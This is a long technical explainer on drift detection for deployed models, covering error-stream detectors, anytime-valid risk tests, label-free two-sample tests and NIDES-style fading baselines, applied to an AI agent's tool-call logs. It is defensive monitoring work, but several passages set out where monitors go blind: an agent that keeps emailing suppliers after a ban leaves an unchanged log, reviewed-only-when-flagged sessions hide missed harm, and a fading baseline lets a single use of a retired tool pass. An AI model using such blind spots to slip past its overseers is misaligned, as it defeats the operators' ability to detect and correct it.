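With naive Bayes, ADWIN detected drift about five times as fast as DDM but raised false alarms about 25 times as often. With the Hoeffding tree, DDM had the most false alarms of the three detectors. An operator choosing a detector from published figures should therefore check which model produced the errors. The mean delays also leave out missed drifts, so a detector that finds only the obvious ones looks faster than it is.

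In Oda's tests, DDM at its default settings raised an alarm in 80% of the streams in which nothing had changed. Oda then looked for settings that gave no false alarms on a separate set of unchanging streams. No setting achieved this for DDM, and Page-Hinkley achieved it only with a threshold so high that it missed every drift in one family of test streams. There were only ten streams of each type, so the percentages are rough, but the problem with DDM is clear. In the original tests by Gama and colleagues, DDM raised no alarm on census data from a single point in time, but this shows only that it can avoid false alarms on one stable dataset.

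Artificial streams may be easier or harder than real ones. Cerqueira and colleagues inserted changes at known points in seven real datasets and tested 14 detectors. Three lesser-known methods, SEED, STEPD and ABCD, did best overall. Detectors did better on each dataset when tuned on the other six than with their default settings. Before inserting the changes, the researchers shuffled the records to remove any unknown drift, which also removed daily and weekly patterns. A detector could well raise more false alarms in a live system, where those patterns remain.

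### Why daily tests raise false alarms

False alarms become likely if an operator replaces the drift detector with an ordinary significance test, run every day, of whether the error rate is higher than when the model was approved. At the 5% level, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so over 30 days with separate data, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. If each test uses all the data so far, the chance grows more slowly because the results overlap, but a false alarm is still practically certain with enough tests.

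In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) tested a standard confidence bound on simulated data whose true average never changed. The bound was designed to be wrong 10% of the time. It met that target when they checked it once, at a sample size chosen in advance. When they recalculated it as the data came in, the share of runs with at least one error quickly passed 10%.

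The usual method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error among the tests. One version for an unlimited number of tests gives day i a share of 6/(π²i²). If the permitted error is 5%, the first day's test may use 3%, but the hundredth day's only about 0.0003%. The total stays below 5%, but later tests need very strong evidence. The correction is also stricter than necessary because it doesn't account for the overlap between tests.

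### Tests that remain valid at every look

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test for whether a model's risk, meaning its average loss, has risen by more than a tolerance chosen in advance. An operator can check the result after every case. The loss can be the error rate or any other measure with fixed limits.

The operator first calculates an upper bound U on the original risk from labelled cases that were not used for training. As new labels arrive, the test updates a lower bound L_t on the average risk since deployment. It raises an alarm when L_t > U + tolerance. The lower bound comes from a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with a stated probability. If the true average risk never exceeds the original risk by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most δ, however often the operator checks.

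This guarantee makes the test slower. In the simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, 1,000 held-out cases put U about 2.5 percentage points above the measured risk. With a measured error rate of 10% and a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the lower bound L_t would have to exceed 17.5% for the test to raise an alarm. If a model works normally for 1,000 cases and its error rate then jumps to 30%, the average since deployment takes 600 more cases to reach 17.5%, and L_t takes longer. DDM detects the same jump after about 104 cases, but without this guarantee.

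The tolerance keeps harmless changes from triggering the test. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits, then tested it on blurred, shifted or scribbled-on versions. Only the shifted digits consistently raised the error rate by more than the 10-point tolerance, although people would probably find them the easiest to read.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, describe a related test as a series of bets against the claim that the expected loss is never above a limit r. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1. After t cases, the wealth is

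M_t = Π (1 + λ_i × (z_i − r)), multiplied over all cases i up to t,

where z_i is the loss on case i and λ_i is the stake, chosen before the outcome is known. If the claim is true, no way of choosing the stakes can make the wealth grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. For a 5% chance of a false alarm, the alarm level is therefore 20.

With r at 0.1 and a constant stake of 1, each error multiplies the wealth by 1.9 and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.9. At an error rate of 30%, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 25 cases. But if 1,000 cases at the normal 10% come first, the wealth typically shrinks to less than a trillionth of its starting value, and the alarm comes about 280 cases after the error rate jumps to 30%. With smaller stakes, the wealth shrinks less in good periods but also grows more slowly in bad ones.

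The operator can solve this problem by starting a new test at every case and raising an alarm when any test reaches its limit. This weakens the guarantee, because false alarms will eventually occur, but the first one takes at least 1/δ cases on average. With δ at 5%, that could be as little as 20 cases, so a monitor that checks every case needs a much smaller δ. With δ at 0.0001, the average is at least 10,000 cases, and the betting test above would need about 78 cases after the jump to detect it. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) gives another way to turn confidence sequences into a change detector. Its expected delay is shorter when the rise in loss is larger.

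Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, applied both kinds of guarantee to models that predict which US homeowners will pay off their mortgages early. Early repayments surge whenever interest rates fall, so Xu took each month's total as given and tested only whether the models' scores still identified the loans that were repaid early. One test, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, raised no alarm from January 2016 through August 2025. A restarted rule, which averages at least 20 months before a false alarm, signalled a change in April 2018 for a model left unchanged since 2015. These results are compatible because the first test checks whether the link between scores and repayments has fallen below a set minimum, while the restarted rule reacts to any change in that link.

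All these guarantees depend on assumptions about the data. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, studied a betting test that assumes exchangeability, meaning that the order of the results carries no information. They used it to monitor forecasts of electricity use, traffic, weather and similar series. At the 5% level, it raised alarms in all 135 runs on real data with no added errors, but in at most 1 of 60 runs on artificial data that met the assumption.

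Some of the alarms on real data may have been correct, since real series do drift. But Han and Qu also ran the whole forecasting system on artificial data without drift, and the test raised alarms in all 60 runs. Each forecast covered 96 steps, so consecutive labels overlapped almost completely, and the system kept adjusting to them. The risk tests by Podkopaev and Ramdas and by Timans and colleagues do not assume exchangeability, so this failure does not directly apply to them. But it shows why an operator should try a test on data known to be free of drift before relying on its stated false-alarm rate.

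### Late, costly and selected labels

Late labels delay every alarm by at least as long as the labels take to arrive. Oda measured this with a detector that normally found a drift after 1,300 cases. It needed 2,300 cases when labels came 1,000 cases late and 3,300 when they came 2,000 late, still with no false alarms. In a system that handles 500 cases a day and waits 30 days for labels, about 15,000 cases pass before the first error caused by a drift becomes visible, so it makes little difference whether the detector then needs 104 cases or 256. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* calls error monitoring impractical when labels take a long time to arrive. Such delays are often found in production systems, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which deals with fraud and other risk decisions.

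Some outcomes also become known sooner than others. A loan that defaults in its second month has a label immediately, but a loan repaid in full has one only at the end of its term. The newest labels therefore contain too many defaults, and a detector that uses them as they arrive may raise a false alarm. Waiting until all the loans from a month have labels avoids this, but the delay then depends on the slowest label.

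When labels are costly, operators usually label only a sample, which lengthens the delay. If a person checks one case in 16, 1,664 cases must pass before DDM has the 104 labelled cases it needs. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce this delay by having a second model label the remaining cases. They compare its labels with the true ones on the sample to estimate how much its mistakes distort the measured risk, then correct for this. The false-alarm guarantee holds even if the second model is inaccurate, but a more accurate one gives earlier alarms.

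An experiment with this method used a small language model that answered exam-style questions, with one true label and 15 machine-made ones at each step. After the questions became harder, the average risk passed the permitted level at step 280. The method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, which used only the true labels. The gain is modest, and the default settings allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is more than many operators would accept.

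Both the sample and the correction work only if the labelled cases are typical of the rest. The model's own decisions often determine which cases get labels. A lender finds out whether approved applicants repay, but not whether refused applicants would have. If the model starts to refuse many reliable applicants, its measured error rate does not change, and waiting for more labels will not trigger an alarm. The lender can approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse, at the cost of some bad loans. With a share of 1%, collecting 104 labels takes about 10,400 such applicants.

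The same problem affects an operator whose staff review only the agent sessions that a monitor has flagged. The operator can use their labels to detect an increase in false alarms, but not an increase in harmful sessions that the monitor misses.

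## How is drift detected without correct answers?

An operator without labels can compare data from two periods. For example, the log of an agent's tool calls shows what the agent did last week and what it did when the company approved it. Most label-free detectors take a reference sample from the earlier period and a current sample from the later one, then test whether both could plausibly have come from the same distribution.

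Such a test reduces the difference between the samples to one number, the statistic. It then calculates the p-value, which is the probability of getting a statistic at least that large if nothing had changed. The alarm goes off when the p-value falls below a chosen level, often 5%.

Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, define drift as a statistical dependence between data and time, which means a record's contents give some clue to its date. These tests all check for that dependence. A two-sample test reduces time to "before" and "after", and it can miss drift if the dividing line is in the wrong place. Suppose an agent's behaviour changes from A to B and back to A. If the line falls in the middle of B, both samples contain the same mixture and the test detects no drift. Where several changes are likely, Hinder and colleagues recommend methods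 that analyse a whole stretch of data without dividing it.

### Tool calls and other categories

For data in categories, the usual test is Pearson's chi-square test. If the operator treats the baseline shares as exact, the statistic is

χ² = Σ (O_a − E_a)² / E_a, summed over all actions a,

where O_a is the number of calls to tool a in the current sample and E_a is the number that the baseline predicts. With four tools, chance alone pushes the statistic above 7.8 only 5% of the time.

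The four-tool agent's baseline was 60% reads, 25% searches, 10% writes and 5% calls to the export tool. Suppose reads fall to 58% and writes rise to 12%. In a sample of 1,000 calls, that means 580 reads instead of 600 and 120 writes instead of 100. The statistic is 20²/600 + 20²/100 = 4.7, which is not significant. In a sample of 10,000 calls with the same shares, it is 200²/6,000 + 200²/1,000 = 46.7, far above 7.8. (If the baseline is itself a sample of the same size, its own noise roughly halves these figures, to 2.2 and 21.6.)

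The shift is two calls in every hundred in both samples. With enough calls, any change becomes significant, and this one does at about 1,700. A significant result therefore means that a change is probably real, not that it is large or important. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) makes a related criticism of tests on single variables. These tests correctly detect changes in the inputs, but their results don't depend on the model's performance, so they can raise alarms when performance has not suffered.

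An operator therefore also needs a measure of the size of the change. One is the total variation distance, which is 0.02 here. Another is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(a) log₂(P(a)/M(a)) + ½ Σ Q(a) log₂(Q(a)/M(a)).

Terms with a share of zero count as zero. The divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no tools in common. Unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence, it stays finite when a tool disappears, because M is above zero for every tool that appears in either sample.

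The small shift has a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.0008. The larger shift described earlier, in which writes rose to 25% and the export tool disappeared, has a divergence of 0.052. The export tool accounts for nearly half of the larger divergence but only a sixth of the total variation distance, so the divergence suits an operator who cares about rare tools that appear or vanish.

The operator can require both a small p-value and a minimum distance before the alarm goes off. Setting that minimum requires knowledge of the agent's work. Two extra writes per hundred calls hardly matter if the agent drafts memos, but they could matter a great deal if it edits payroll records.

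### Calls from the same task

The chi-square test assumes that calls are independent, but calls from the same task tend to be similar, so they carry less information than the same number of calls from different tasks. If each task has m calls and calls within a task have correlation ρ, the statistic is too large by a factor of roughly 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 20 calls per task and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 6.7. The 10,000 calls carry about as much information as 1,500 independent ones, so the statistic falls from 46.7 to 7.0 and is no longer significant.

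Simulations show that the problem can be severe. *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (2020) simulated pairs of unrelated series that changed state only occasionally. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for categorical data, usually found a relationship between them. In *Composite empirical likelihood for multisample clustered data* (2016), the Wilcoxon test, a common way to compare two samples of numbers, had a false alarm rate far above the intended 5% on clustered data. A resampling test designed for clusters kept the rate between 5.1% and 6.2%.

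An operator can apply the same principle to a permutation test, which shuffles records between the two samples many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the real one. Shuffling whole tasks instead of single calls keeps the clustering of the real samples.

Repeated tests create another kind of dependence. If a monitor compares the latest 1,000 calls with the baseline after every new call, consecutive samples share 999 calls. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) shows that the average time to a false alarm can then differ from what the operator intended. The operator can measure the actual average by running the monitor on a simulated stream without drift.

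### Single numbers and many measurements

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares how a single number, such as session length, is distributed in old and new data. For every length z, it computes the share of old sessions and the share of new sessions that last no longer than z. The statistic is the largest gap between the two shares at any z. If 70% of old sessions but 55% of new ones end within ten minutes, the statistic is at least 0.15. With 1,000 independent sessions in each sample, a statistic above about 0.06 is significant at the 5% level.

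When a log has many measurements, the operator can run a KS test on each and apply the Bonferroni correction. With 20 measurements, the operator would then report drift only if at least one p-value was below 0.25%. These tests miss changes in how the measurements relate to each other. Suppose an agent used to make most of its writes in long sessions and now makes them in short ones. Session lengths and writes per session could each have the same distribution as before, so neither KS test would detect the change. In experiments by Hinder and colleagues on artificial data where only such a relationship changed, the KS test did little better than guessing.

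Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect such changes because it compares whole records. It needs a function k, called a kernel, that gives the similarity of any two records. The statistic is

MMD² = average k(old, old′) + average k(new, new′) − 2 × average k(old, new).

If the samples come from the same distribution, old and new records are as similar to each other as they are among themselves, and MMD² is close to zero. In a simple case, k is 1 for two calls to the same tool and 0 otherwise. MMD² is then the sum of the squared differences in each tool's share of calls, or 0.10² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.035 for the larger shift in the four-tool agent. A permutation test converts MMD² into a p-value.

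The kernel can also compare whole sessions, for example by counting the sequences of calls they share. However, the choice of kernel determines which changes the test detects easily, and the test compares every pair of records, which means about two million pairs for two samples of 1,000.

Irrelevant measurements weaken all these tests. When Hinder and colleagues added measurements that did not drift, MMD missed more of the real drift. The KS tests were prone to false alarms, because with enough measurements, one will usually look different by chance. Stricter thresholds remove those false alarms but also make real drift harder to detect.

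### Classifiers and model outputs

Another method is to train a classifier to tell old records from new ones. The operator labels each record old or new, trains the classifier on half of the records and tests it on the rest. If the two samples are equally large and nothing has changed, the classifier should be right about half the time. With 1,000 independent test records, accuracy above about 52.6% is significant.

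The best possible accuracy is ½ + d/2, where d is the total variation distance. After the larger shift in the four-tool agent, even the best possible classifier could date only 57.5% of single calls correctly. It could do better with whole sessions, which contain more clues. An analyst can also read the records it dates most confidently to see what has changed, which a p-value alone doesn't show.

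The type of classifier affects how well this works. In experiments by Hinder and colleagues, logistic regression, which separates the periods with a straight line, worked well when the data had moved in one direction but did no better than guessing when only the relationship between measurements had changed.

Operators can detect drift with less computation by using the outputs of the model they have already deployed. For a model that sorts emails, the operator can compare the old and new shares of predicted categories with a chi-square test, or run a KS test on the probability the model gives to each category. This reduces thousands of measurements to a few without training anything new. OWAD, a system by Han and colleagues, applies the same principle to the scores of a security monitor.

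### Which tests find the most drift

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) ran the best-known comparison of these tests in *Failing Loudly*. They used two sets of labelled images, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They altered the test images by adding noise, rotating them, removing some or all examples of one category, or making tiny changes designed to fool the model. They varied the strength of the alteration, the share of images affected and the sample size, and repeated each test on five random splits of the data. The table gives the share of shifts detected at the 5% significance level.

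| Test | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS on the model's output probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS on raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on features from an untrained network | 43% | 61% | not run |
| MMD on raw pixels | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Classifier separating old from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Chi-square on predicted categories | 22% | 46% | 57% |

Tests on output probabilities did best overall in Rabanser and colleagues' comparison. They were surprised that many separate KS tests did about as well as MMD, despite the heavy correction for multiple testing. The classifier needed large samples, partly because it used half of each for training.

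"Failing Loudly" found an unintended shift in MNIST, whose training and test images are supposed to come from the same distribution. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set. A test comparing the two sets of sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the difference did no noticeable harm to the model.

Later comparisons confirmed parts of this ranking. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) reports that in Koch and colleagues' study of medical images, output tests and classifiers both detected the shifts, while MMD was less accurate. It adds that the classifier is impractical for continuous monitoring because it must be retrained for every new sample.

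*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) repeated three of the original tests, closely reproduced their results, and broke the results down by type of shift. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, KS tests on pixels detected none of the alterations designed to fool the model, and MMD detected 7%. These alterations barely change the pixels but do change the model's outputs. In the original experiments, KS tests on outputs detected 83% of such alterations across the two image sets.

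Output tests can still fail on subtle shifts between real datasets. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) tested several methods on three shifts known to harm the model. One shift used CIFAR-10.1, a new set of photographs collected to resemble CIFAR-10. With 50 photographs and a permitted false-alarm rate of 10%, output tests detected this shift 12% of the time, a classifier 4% and a version of MMD 5%, so none clearly beat chance. On heart disease data from different hospitals, the classifier detected the shift 98% of the time and output tests 46%. An operator therefore can't choose a test from its average rank alone, and should try it on changes like those expected in the system.

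### Why inputs alone cannot reveal a change in P(Y|X)

All the tests so far check for a change in P(X), but P(Y|X) can change while P(X) stays the same. For example, let X be 0 or 1 with equal probability.

Before the change, Y = X.
After the change, Y = 1 − X.

If Y always equalled X but now never does, and P(X) is unchanged, a model that predicts Y = X goes from always right to always wrong. Its predictions and confidence depend only on X, so their distributions are also unchanged. No test on the inputs, predictions or confidence can detect this drift better than guessing, however much data it has.

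The same can happen to an agent. Suppose a company allows its agent to email suppliers until 1 June and forbids it afterwards. If the agent keeps emailing them as before, its June log will look like its May log, even though every email to a supplier now breaks the new rule.

*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves a version of this limit for models that rank company shares. If only P(Y|X) changes, no combination of error scores calculated from the inputs can detect the change better than chance. To get around this, the paper proposes using partial outcomes, which become known before the full forecast period ends.

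Error streams have the opposite weakness, since they can miss drift that doesn't affect the model's errors. Hinder and colleagues therefore advise against error-based detectors for general monitoring, whereas Bayram and colleagues see an advantage in detectors that don't respond to harmless drift. The disagreement is about the purpose of the monitor. An operator who wants to know whether a model still works can ignore harmless drift, but one looking for any new behaviour in an agent needs to detect it.

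### Assumptions that replace labels

To estimate harm without new labels, an operator has to assume that part of the relation between X and Y has stayed the same. One option is to assume P(Y|X) is unchanged. In the earlier example of a model that errs more often on rare cases, the operator could then calculate the new error rate, 13.2%, from the growth in rare cases.

This calculation can go wrong if the data are faulty. Suppose a model predicts which customers will cancel a subscription, and the recorded ages suddenly rise. The company may have attracted older customers, or a software fault may have replaced missing ages with 99. If the cause is a fault, the customers behave as before, so the error rate for customers who really are old is a poor guide to the model's error rate on these records.

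*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by reproducing both kinds of change in old data that already have labels. It uses the altered data to estimate the model's current performance and how much it would improve if engineers repaired the fault. In tests on real datasets with simulated faults, treating the two causes separately generally improved both estimates. The method still depends on correctly identifying which cause produced the change.

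Another option is to assume label shift, in which the share of each answer changes but P(X|Y), the distribution of inputs for each answer, does not. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) uses this assumption to detect changes without true labels. For example, suppose a monitor flags 90% of harmful sessions and 5% of harmless ones. If it flags a share r of all sessions, the harmful share h is

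h = (r − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05).

Suppose the monitor flags 5.85% of sessions when 1% of all sessions are harmful. If it later flags 9.25%, the formula gives an estimated harmful share of 5%. But harmless behaviour may have changed instead. If the monitor now flags 8.4% of harmless sessions and the harmful share is still 1%, it also flags about 9.25% of sessions overall. The label-shift assumption is therefore risky for an agent, whose legitimate work often changes, and the flagged share alone can't show whether the assumption holds.

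### Tests that try to flag only harmful shifts

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) adapts Podkopaev and Ramdas's risk test, which needs the label of every case, to work without new labels. It uses a second model, trained on old labelled data, to predict how large the deployed model's error will be on each input. These predictions can be inaccurate as long as they rank most of the large errors above the small ones.

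The operator then uses other labelled data to choose two thresholds, one that defines a large true error and one for the estimated error. In deployment, the test tracks the share of cases whose estimated error exceeds its threshold. Suppose that during calibration the estimator flagged 20% of cases, and that 3% of all cases were flagged despite having small true errors. If it later flags 35% of cases, and the share of false flags has not increased, at least 32% of the new cases have large errors. The test uses a confidence sequence to account for sampling error, so the operator can check the result after every case.

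The false-alarm guarantee requires that, at every point in deployment, the average share of cases the estimator wrongly flags be no higher than it was during calibration. Amoukou and colleagues don't claim that this condition always holds exactly, but they found only small violations in their experiments.

The guarantee also covers only false alarms. If the correct answers change while the inputs stay the same, the estimated errors don't change and the test raises no alarm.

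In over 7,000 simulated shifts on four datasets, the test detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version, which tracked the average estimated error, detected 67%, with 41% of its alarms false. On US census data, where the shifts came from real differences between states and years, the test detected only 48% of the harmful shifts, but 1.9% of its alarms were false. Any increase in error counted as harmful, so some of the missed increases may have been very small.

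Disagreement between models is another possible sign of harm. Models that agree on familiar data can give different answers on unfamiliar data, where the training examples did not determine the answer. Nguyen and colleagues use this in a method called D3M. They train a model whose last layer can produce many slightly different versions of its predictions. On held-out data from the original distribution, they repeatedly record how far the most divergent version is from the main prediction. D3M raises an alarm when disagreement in deployment exceeds nearly all of the recorded values.

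On the CIFAR-10.1 photographs, where the ordinary tests had done no better than chance, D3M detected the shift 74% of the time with 50 samples. Detectron, an older disagreement test, detected it 83% of the time but needs the original training data and extra training during deployment. D3M also raised few alarms on hospital records from 2018 onwards, when the model's performance barely changed. But its results can vary widely with small samples. On the heart-disease data, its detection rate with 20 patients averaged 25%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points between runs. Its guarantees also depend on assumptions about how the inputs and correct answers change. Models that all learned the same outdated rule may continue to agree.

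*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proposes a detector for tabular foundation models, which are large pretrained models for data in tables. The detector raises an alarm only if one measure shows that the inputs have shifted and another indicates harm. This should reduce alarms over harmless shifts, but it also means the detector misses harm that occurs without a visible change in the inputs, which the paper considers possible but rare. The paper also concludes that no absolute limit on false alarms is possible once the data have shifted, because the calibration data no longer represent the deployment data.

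### What labels add

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines a test that uses labels with one that uses only inputs. The main test scores how strange each new case is, for example by the size of the model's error, and calculates the share of calibration cases that are at least as strange. If nothing has changed, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test bets against this even spread, with the same kind of limit on false alarms as the betting tests described earlier.

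When the input-only test detects a change, the main test starts giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new inputs, which lets it adjust to mild changes in P(X). In one experiment with medical spending data, the inputs shifted towards cases that were easier to predict. An unweighted test raised an alarm anyway, but the weighted one did not. If both tests detect a change, Prinster and colleagues diagnose an input shift too large for the weights to correct. If only the main test does, they diagnose a change in P(Y|X).

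On three datasets where P(Y|X) changed, the main test raised an alarm after an average of 116 to 190 cases, while Podkopaev and Ramdas's test took 537 to 803 with the same limit on false alarms. The advantage was much smaller under a weaker guarantee, which sets only the average time before a false alarm. Under that guarantee, both methods took about 155 cases on bicycle-rental data.

The false-alarm guarantee assumes that P(Y|X) is unchanged and that the weights correctly describe the change in inputs. It also requires "bag sufficiency", which means that a new case may depend on which earlier cases occurred but not on their order. An agent's log could easily violate this condition, because the next call often depends on the one just before it. Early versions of the paper omitted the condition, and Prinster and colleagues corrected the theorem after a review with the AI model Claude Opus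 5 exposed the gap. They report that the experiments were unaffected.

Zhang and colleagues object that the assumptions behind purely label-free tests are hard to check, so their method requires some true labels at every step. Even a few labels can reveal drift that no amount of unlabelled data would show. In the example where Y changes from X to 1 − X, a model that had always been right would be wrong on the first labelled case after the change.

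## How does a baseline let old behaviour fade, and how fast should it?

Every label-free test compares recent data with a reference sample, and someone has to decide how old that sample can be. If it dates from the day the company approved the agent, every legitimate change since then counts as drift. Many monitors avoid this by giving records less weight as they age. SRI's intrusion-detection system NIDES did this in the early 1990s, and its designers wrote down their reasons for almost every choice.

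### Two profiles for each user

NIDES read a computer's audit records, which log events such as opening a file or running a command. It kept a long-term profile of each user and updated it once a day. Each update multiplied all the stored counts by a factor slightly below 1, then added that day's counts. Javitz and Valdes (1994), in *The NIDES Statistical Component*, recommended a factor that halves the weight of old records every 30 days, though a security officer could choose another half-life.

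A second, short-term profile described the user's recent behaviour. Its half-life was about 100 records, so the 200th most recent record had a quarter of the weight of the newest. NIDES raised an alarm when the two profiles differed more than usual for that user.

It made the comparison separately for each measure, such as commands used, files opened or processor time. For a measure with categories, the difference was

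Q = Σ (g_a − f_a)² / V_a, summed over all categories a,

where f_a is the long-term share of category a and g_a its recent share. V_a is the approximate variance of g_a, or f_a(1 − f_a)/N, and N is the effective number of records in the short-term profile, about 145 for a half-life of 100. NIDES never let V_a fall below 0.01/N, because otherwise a category with a share near zero could produce an enormous Q by itself.

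Q resembles the chi-square statistic, but the usual chi-square thresholds don't apply to it. Anderson, Lunt and colleagues (1995), in *Detecting Unusual Program Behavior Using the Statistical Component*, give two reasons: audit records depend on one another, and a short-term profile may rest on very few of them. NIDES therefore kept a history of Q for each user and measure, and looked up how often Q had been at least as large as it was now. It converted that frequency into a score, S, on a common scale. If Q had been that high 20% of the time, S was 1.28, and if only 10% of the time, 1.65. The overall score was the average of the squares,

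T² = (S₁² + S₂² + … + S_n²) / n,

and alarms depended on how T² compared with its own past values.

Users with erratic habits had to deviate further to set off an alarm, because their histories already contained many large values of Q. The history of Q also faded with a 30-day half-life, so after a user changed jobs, NIDES adjusted both its record of what the user did and its tolerance for variation.

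### Rare and new categories

A long-term profile of file use could contain hundreds of names, most with shares far below 1%. If an intruder browsed these files, each might make up around 2% of recent use, and no single difference would be significant. NIDES therefore pooled the rarest categories at each update until their combined share reached a limit such as 1%. If the intruder's browsing then made up 30% of recent file use, the change was easy to see against the pool's long-term share of about 1%.

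Javitz and Valdes acknowledged that pooling makes it harder to detect an intruder who keeps opening one rare file, because the pool's expected share is larger than that file's own. NIDES still counted each category separately, so a file could leave the pool once its owner began to use it more.

NIDES also had a category for anything missing from the long-term profile. Suppose the profile shows that new commands normally make up 0.1% of a user's records, or an average of 0.2 in every 200. If four of the last 200 records are commands the profile does not contain, the recent share of new commands is 2%.

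When a category's share decayed below a set limit, NIDES deleted it from the profile and treated its next use as new. Javitz and Valdes pointed out that "new" in NIDES therefore meant "not used recently". NIDES treated a command that the user had run every day two years earlier the same as one the user had never run.

### Reasons for gradual fading and for counting records

Javitz and Valdes preferred gradual fading to a sliding window for three reasons. Fading needs little storage, since the system can multiply a running total by a constant and add the newest record, whereas a window has to store every record until it expires. The length of a window would also be arbitrary, because a continuous stream of work has no boundary between past and present. Finally, they wanted a record's influence to shrink smoothly with age, while a window gives each record full weight until it expires and none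 afterwards.

NIDES aged its long-term profile by the day, but most of its short-term profiles by the number of records. Earlier versions had aged the short-term profiles by elapsed time and could not distinguish a small amount of very suspicious activity from a large amount of ordinary activity. Counting records solved this and also kept the profiles from fading over nights and weekends. Three measures, with half-lives of 1, 10 and 60 minutes, tracked the volume of activity.

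When fading is measured in records, the same setting can cover very different lengths of time. Users on SRI's own machines generated about 2,000 records a day, so 100 records covered a twentieth of a day's work. In a second project, NIDES monitored programs that generated about ten records a day, so 100 records covered ten days. An operator would see the same difference after giving a busy coding agent and a rarely used payroll agent the same half-life in calls.

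### The mathematics of a half-life

With half-life H, a record of age t has the weight

w(t) = 2^(−t/H).

A system can get the same result by multiplying the old totals at each update by a forgetting factor, λ = 2^(−1/H), where H is the half-life measured in updates. For daily updates and a half-life of 30 days, λ is 0.977.

The profile's effective length is the sum of all the weights, 1/(1 − λ), which is close to H/ln 2, or 1.44 half-lives. With a 30-day half-life, the profile contains the equivalent of about 43 full days of records, however long the system has been running. Anderson and colleagues use a forgetting factor of 0.8 as an example. The third step back has a weight of 0.8³ = 0.512, so the half-life is about three records, and the effective length is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. As a rule of thumb, they take the effective length to be 1.5 half-lives. The exact ratio of effective length to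 half-life is higher for very short half-lives and approaches 1.44 for long ones.

It helps to compare a fading baseline with a sliding window whose records have the same average age. The average age is about 1.44 half-lives for the fading baseline and half the window's length for the sliding window, so the matching window is about 2.9 half-lives long. A window of this length also has the same sampling noise as the fading baseline. For example, a 30-day half-life corresponds to an 87-day window.

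The four-tool agent's old export tool fades slowly from the baseline. It made up 5% of the baseline when the company retired it. If the agent keeps making 1,000 calls a day, the tool's share after t days is 5% × 2^(−t/30), which is 2.5% after one month, 1.25% after two, and 0.1% after about 169 days.

How fast old behaviour fades depends on traffic. If the agent's workload doubles on the day of the change, new calls dilute the old ones faster, and the old calls' share of the baseline falls to 0.1% after about 140 days. A complete shutdown doesn't change the shares, because every count shrinks by the same factor. But it leaves the baseline with less data, so the first days after the restart shift it more than usual.

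### What fading gains

We can calculate the benefit by applying NIDES's Q to the four-tool agent. Suppose writes rise overnight from 10% to 25% of its calls and export calls fall from 5% to zero. The table shows how much the higher share of writes, the absence of export calls, and a hypothetical burst of five export calls would each contribute to Q.

| Days since the change | Writes in baseline | Q from writes at 25% | Export tool in baseline | Q from no export calls | Q from five export calls |
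|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 36.2 | 5% | 7.6 | 0.7 |
| 30 | 17.5% | 5.6 | 2.5% | 3.7 | 0.5 |
| 60 | 21.3% | 1.2 | 1.25% | 1.8 | 5.7 |
| 90 | 23.1% | 0.3 | 0.6% | 0.6 | 11.6 |
| 169 | 24.7% | 0.0 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 16.3 |

Forgetting has two benefits here. The monitor stops raising false alarms about legitimate work, since after two months the extra writes add almost nothing to Q. Calls to the retired tool also become notable again. On the day of the change, five export calls add only 0.7 because they match the baseline closely, but half a year later five such calls add 16.3. A frozen baseline would keep producing the values in the first row, so it would continue to flag the writes and accept the export calls.

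The second benefit is limited because a single export call after 169 days adds only about 0.5, so someone who tried the forgotten tool once would probably go unnoticed. To catch that, an operator needs a separate rule for the first use of a tool after a long absence. The first benefit is limited too, because the baseline absorbs harmful behaviour at the same rate as legitimate behaviour.

### Sliding windows and gradual decay

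A sliding window drops old behaviour more abruptly. With an 87-day window, the export tool's share falls in a straight line from 5%, reaching zero on day 87. With a 30-day half-life, its share is still about 0.7% on that day.

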